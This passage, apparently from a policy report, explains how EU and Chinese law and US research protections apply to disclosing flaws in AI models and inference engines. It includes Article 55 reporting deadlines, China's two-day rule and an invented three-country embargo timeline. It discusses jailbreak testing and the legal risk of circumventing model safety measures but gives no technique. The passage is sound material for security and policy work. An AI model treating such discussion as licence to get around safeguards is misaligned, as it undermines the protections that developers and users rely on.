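The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition probably excludes a jailbreak that only makes a model write harmful text. The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to covering such failures, but its reporting duty starts only after serious harm.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A private report of a new jailbreak does not trigger this duty.

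The AI Act itself gives no number of days for these reports. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can choose to sign, does:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

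Meta refused to sign the code, so it hasn't promised to meet these deadlines. It still has to report without undue delay if one of its models falls under Article 55.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters times the training tokens. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so for Qwen3-32B this gives

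6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴

That is below the threshold, so Alibaba probably has no duty under Article 55 to report incidents involving this model, unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. Many popular open-weight models are even smaller.

Open-weight models are only partly exempt from the AI Act. If the licence is genuinely open and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model, the developer doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk, whose developers must report incidents even if they release the weights.

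Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a developer legally only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that. If a badly quantized copy causes serious harm, whoever redistributed it therefore has no duty under Article 55 to report the harm, and the original developer may never hear about it.

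### China's two-day rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply to companies in China that provide hardware or software, and to people there who look for or publish vulnerabilities. A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, giving the affected versions, the technical details and the likely harm. It must also fix the flaw promptly and, if the flaw is in a component, tell the component's supplier.

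The rules also bar finders from publishing a flaw before the provider has a fix, unless they first assess the need with the provider and report to the authorities. Finders may not publish tools made for exploiting flaws, or give details of an unpublished flaw to any person or organisation abroad except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report a vLLM flaw to vLLM, but apparently can't send it to CERT/CC or warn an American host.

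Chinese officials present the rules as a way to get flaws fixed and stop people from selling or sensationalising them. Some of the rules serve that purpose by making providers responsible for repairs, requiring them to accept reports and encouraging them to reward finders. Early notice also lets the government warn operators of important networks, which is one reason American senators complained that their government had no warning of Spectre.

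Foreign critics object that the Chinese government learns of flaws before anyone can fix them and could use them for spying. In Sleight of Hand (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that MIIT passes reports to China's national emergency response centre, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft wrote in its Digital Defense Report for 2022 that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that the new rules were a likely reason.

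Cary and Del Rosso found a link through which intelligence officers could get the reports, but it doesn't show how often they use them. The rise that Microsoft reported coincided with the new rules, but it may have happened because Chinese hackers became better at finding flaws. Still, anyone planning an embargo should assume that a flaw reported to MIIT may reach people who want to exploit it.

Chinese companies face pressure to report flaws promptly to the government. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, to its volunteer maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December. MIIT then suspended the division from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the division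 hadn't reported the flaw promptly.

The rules matter for open-weight models because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the makers of LMDeploy are all in China, and their engineers also contribute to engines based elsewhere. If an embargo includes one of these organisations because its own software has the flaw, the other members should expect MIIT to know within two days. It is less clear what happens when an engineer in China hears of the flaw only as a volunteer for a foreign project. The rules also don't mention AI models, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a "network product".

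Leaving Chinese organisations out would avoid an early report but leave their users exposed, and some of these organisations may be the only ones that can write the fix. A better approach is to notify organisations in stages, as Manion recommended after Spectre, and to apply the same rule in every country. The provider of a flawed engine would be told immediately, even if it is in China, while a Chinese host that only has to install the fix would be told shortly before publication.

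### What a researcher may test

Researchers usually face the least legal risk when they look for flaws on their own computers. Someone who downloads a model and an open-source serving engine isn't entering anyone else's system, so anti-hacking laws hardly apply. They also normally don't have to break a digital lock, which removes the main risk under copyright law.

The model's licence can still restrict testing. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3-32B, doesn't, but Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally circumventing safety measures, which could be read broadly to include testing jailbreaks. Meta seems unlikely to sue a researcher who reports the results privately, but the researcher would be relying on the company's goodwill. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is also illegal to create wherever the model runs.

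Testing a host's service carries more risk. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Sending a service 600 prompts to check whether it runs the right model could count as automatic data collection. The usual penalty is a closed account, though a company could also sue.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v. United States (2021), so violating a website's terms of service is now less likely to count as a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it was written for security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

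American copyright law has a similar gap. It bans breaking digital locks on software. In a 2024 review, officials renewed an exception for good-faith security research but rejected one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. They reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, which a copyright exception wouldn't change.

Longpre and Appel want companies to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. A company would sue only if it had evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. The promise would also cover safety failures, not just security flaws.

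Companies can reasonably worry that an abuser caught extracting harmful answers will claim to be doing research. Clear rules help, for example by requiring researchers to report findings promptly and not to touch other customers' data. A more basic limitation is that a company's promise to protect researchers doesn't bind other companies or prosecutors. A researcher comparing 20 hosts of a DeepSeek model would need a promise from each.

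If a finder suspects that a host runs a vulnerable engine, it is best to install the same version locally, demonstrate the attack there and send the host the result. Attacking the live service adds little evidence and could expose other people's conversations. The finder does have to use the live service to measure how often a hosted model refuses requests, and should ask for written permission if the terms seem to forbid such testing.

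### An exploited flaw in three jurisdictions

In this invented example, an unpaid volunteer in Canada maintains an inference engine. A German company sells a desktop assistant that contains the engine, and a Chinese developer ships the engine in China, bundled with its own model. On 1 March 2027, a finder tells all three about a flaw that lets a stranger run commands. They agree to publish on 31 March.

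| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The Chinese developer's two days are up, and it reports the flaw to MIIT |
| 8 March, 09:00 | A customer tells the German company about a suspicious intrusion |
| 8 March, 15:00 | The company confirms that an attacker used the flaw, and the EU clock starts |
| 9 March, 15:00 | Deadline for the early warning |
| 11 March, 15:00 | Deadline for the second report |
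| 14 March | The volunteer and the German company release a fix |
| 28 March | Deadline for the final report |

By 3 March a government already knows about the flaw, although under Chinese law nobody has broken the embargo. If the Chinese developer's help wasn't needed to write the fix, the finder could have avoided this by telling the developer only when the fix was nearly ready. The other members should at least have known about the two-day rule when they chose a date four weeks away.

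The German company must file its early warning without waiting for the other two. It can ask the German response team to delay sharing the report with other countries, and should if a fix is only days away. It also has to warn affected customers, which effectively ends the embargo. The sensible course is to tell the others immediately and publish a workaround on 9 March. The Chinese developer may need the authorities' approval to publish anything before the fix, but the volunteer and the German company don't.

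The volunteer has no legal deadline, because the engine earns no money. If the German company wants a fix by 14 March, it should write most of the fix itself and ask the volunteer to review it. The duty to share a fix with the maintainer won't apply until December, but a company that keeps its patch private would have to reapply it to every new version of the engine.

The AI Act does not apply if the attacker only copied files from one customer's computer. If those files contained other people's personal data, the customer may have its own 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when it becomes aware of the breach. The customer may have known about the breach before it wrote to the German company, so the company should mention this deadline in its first reply.
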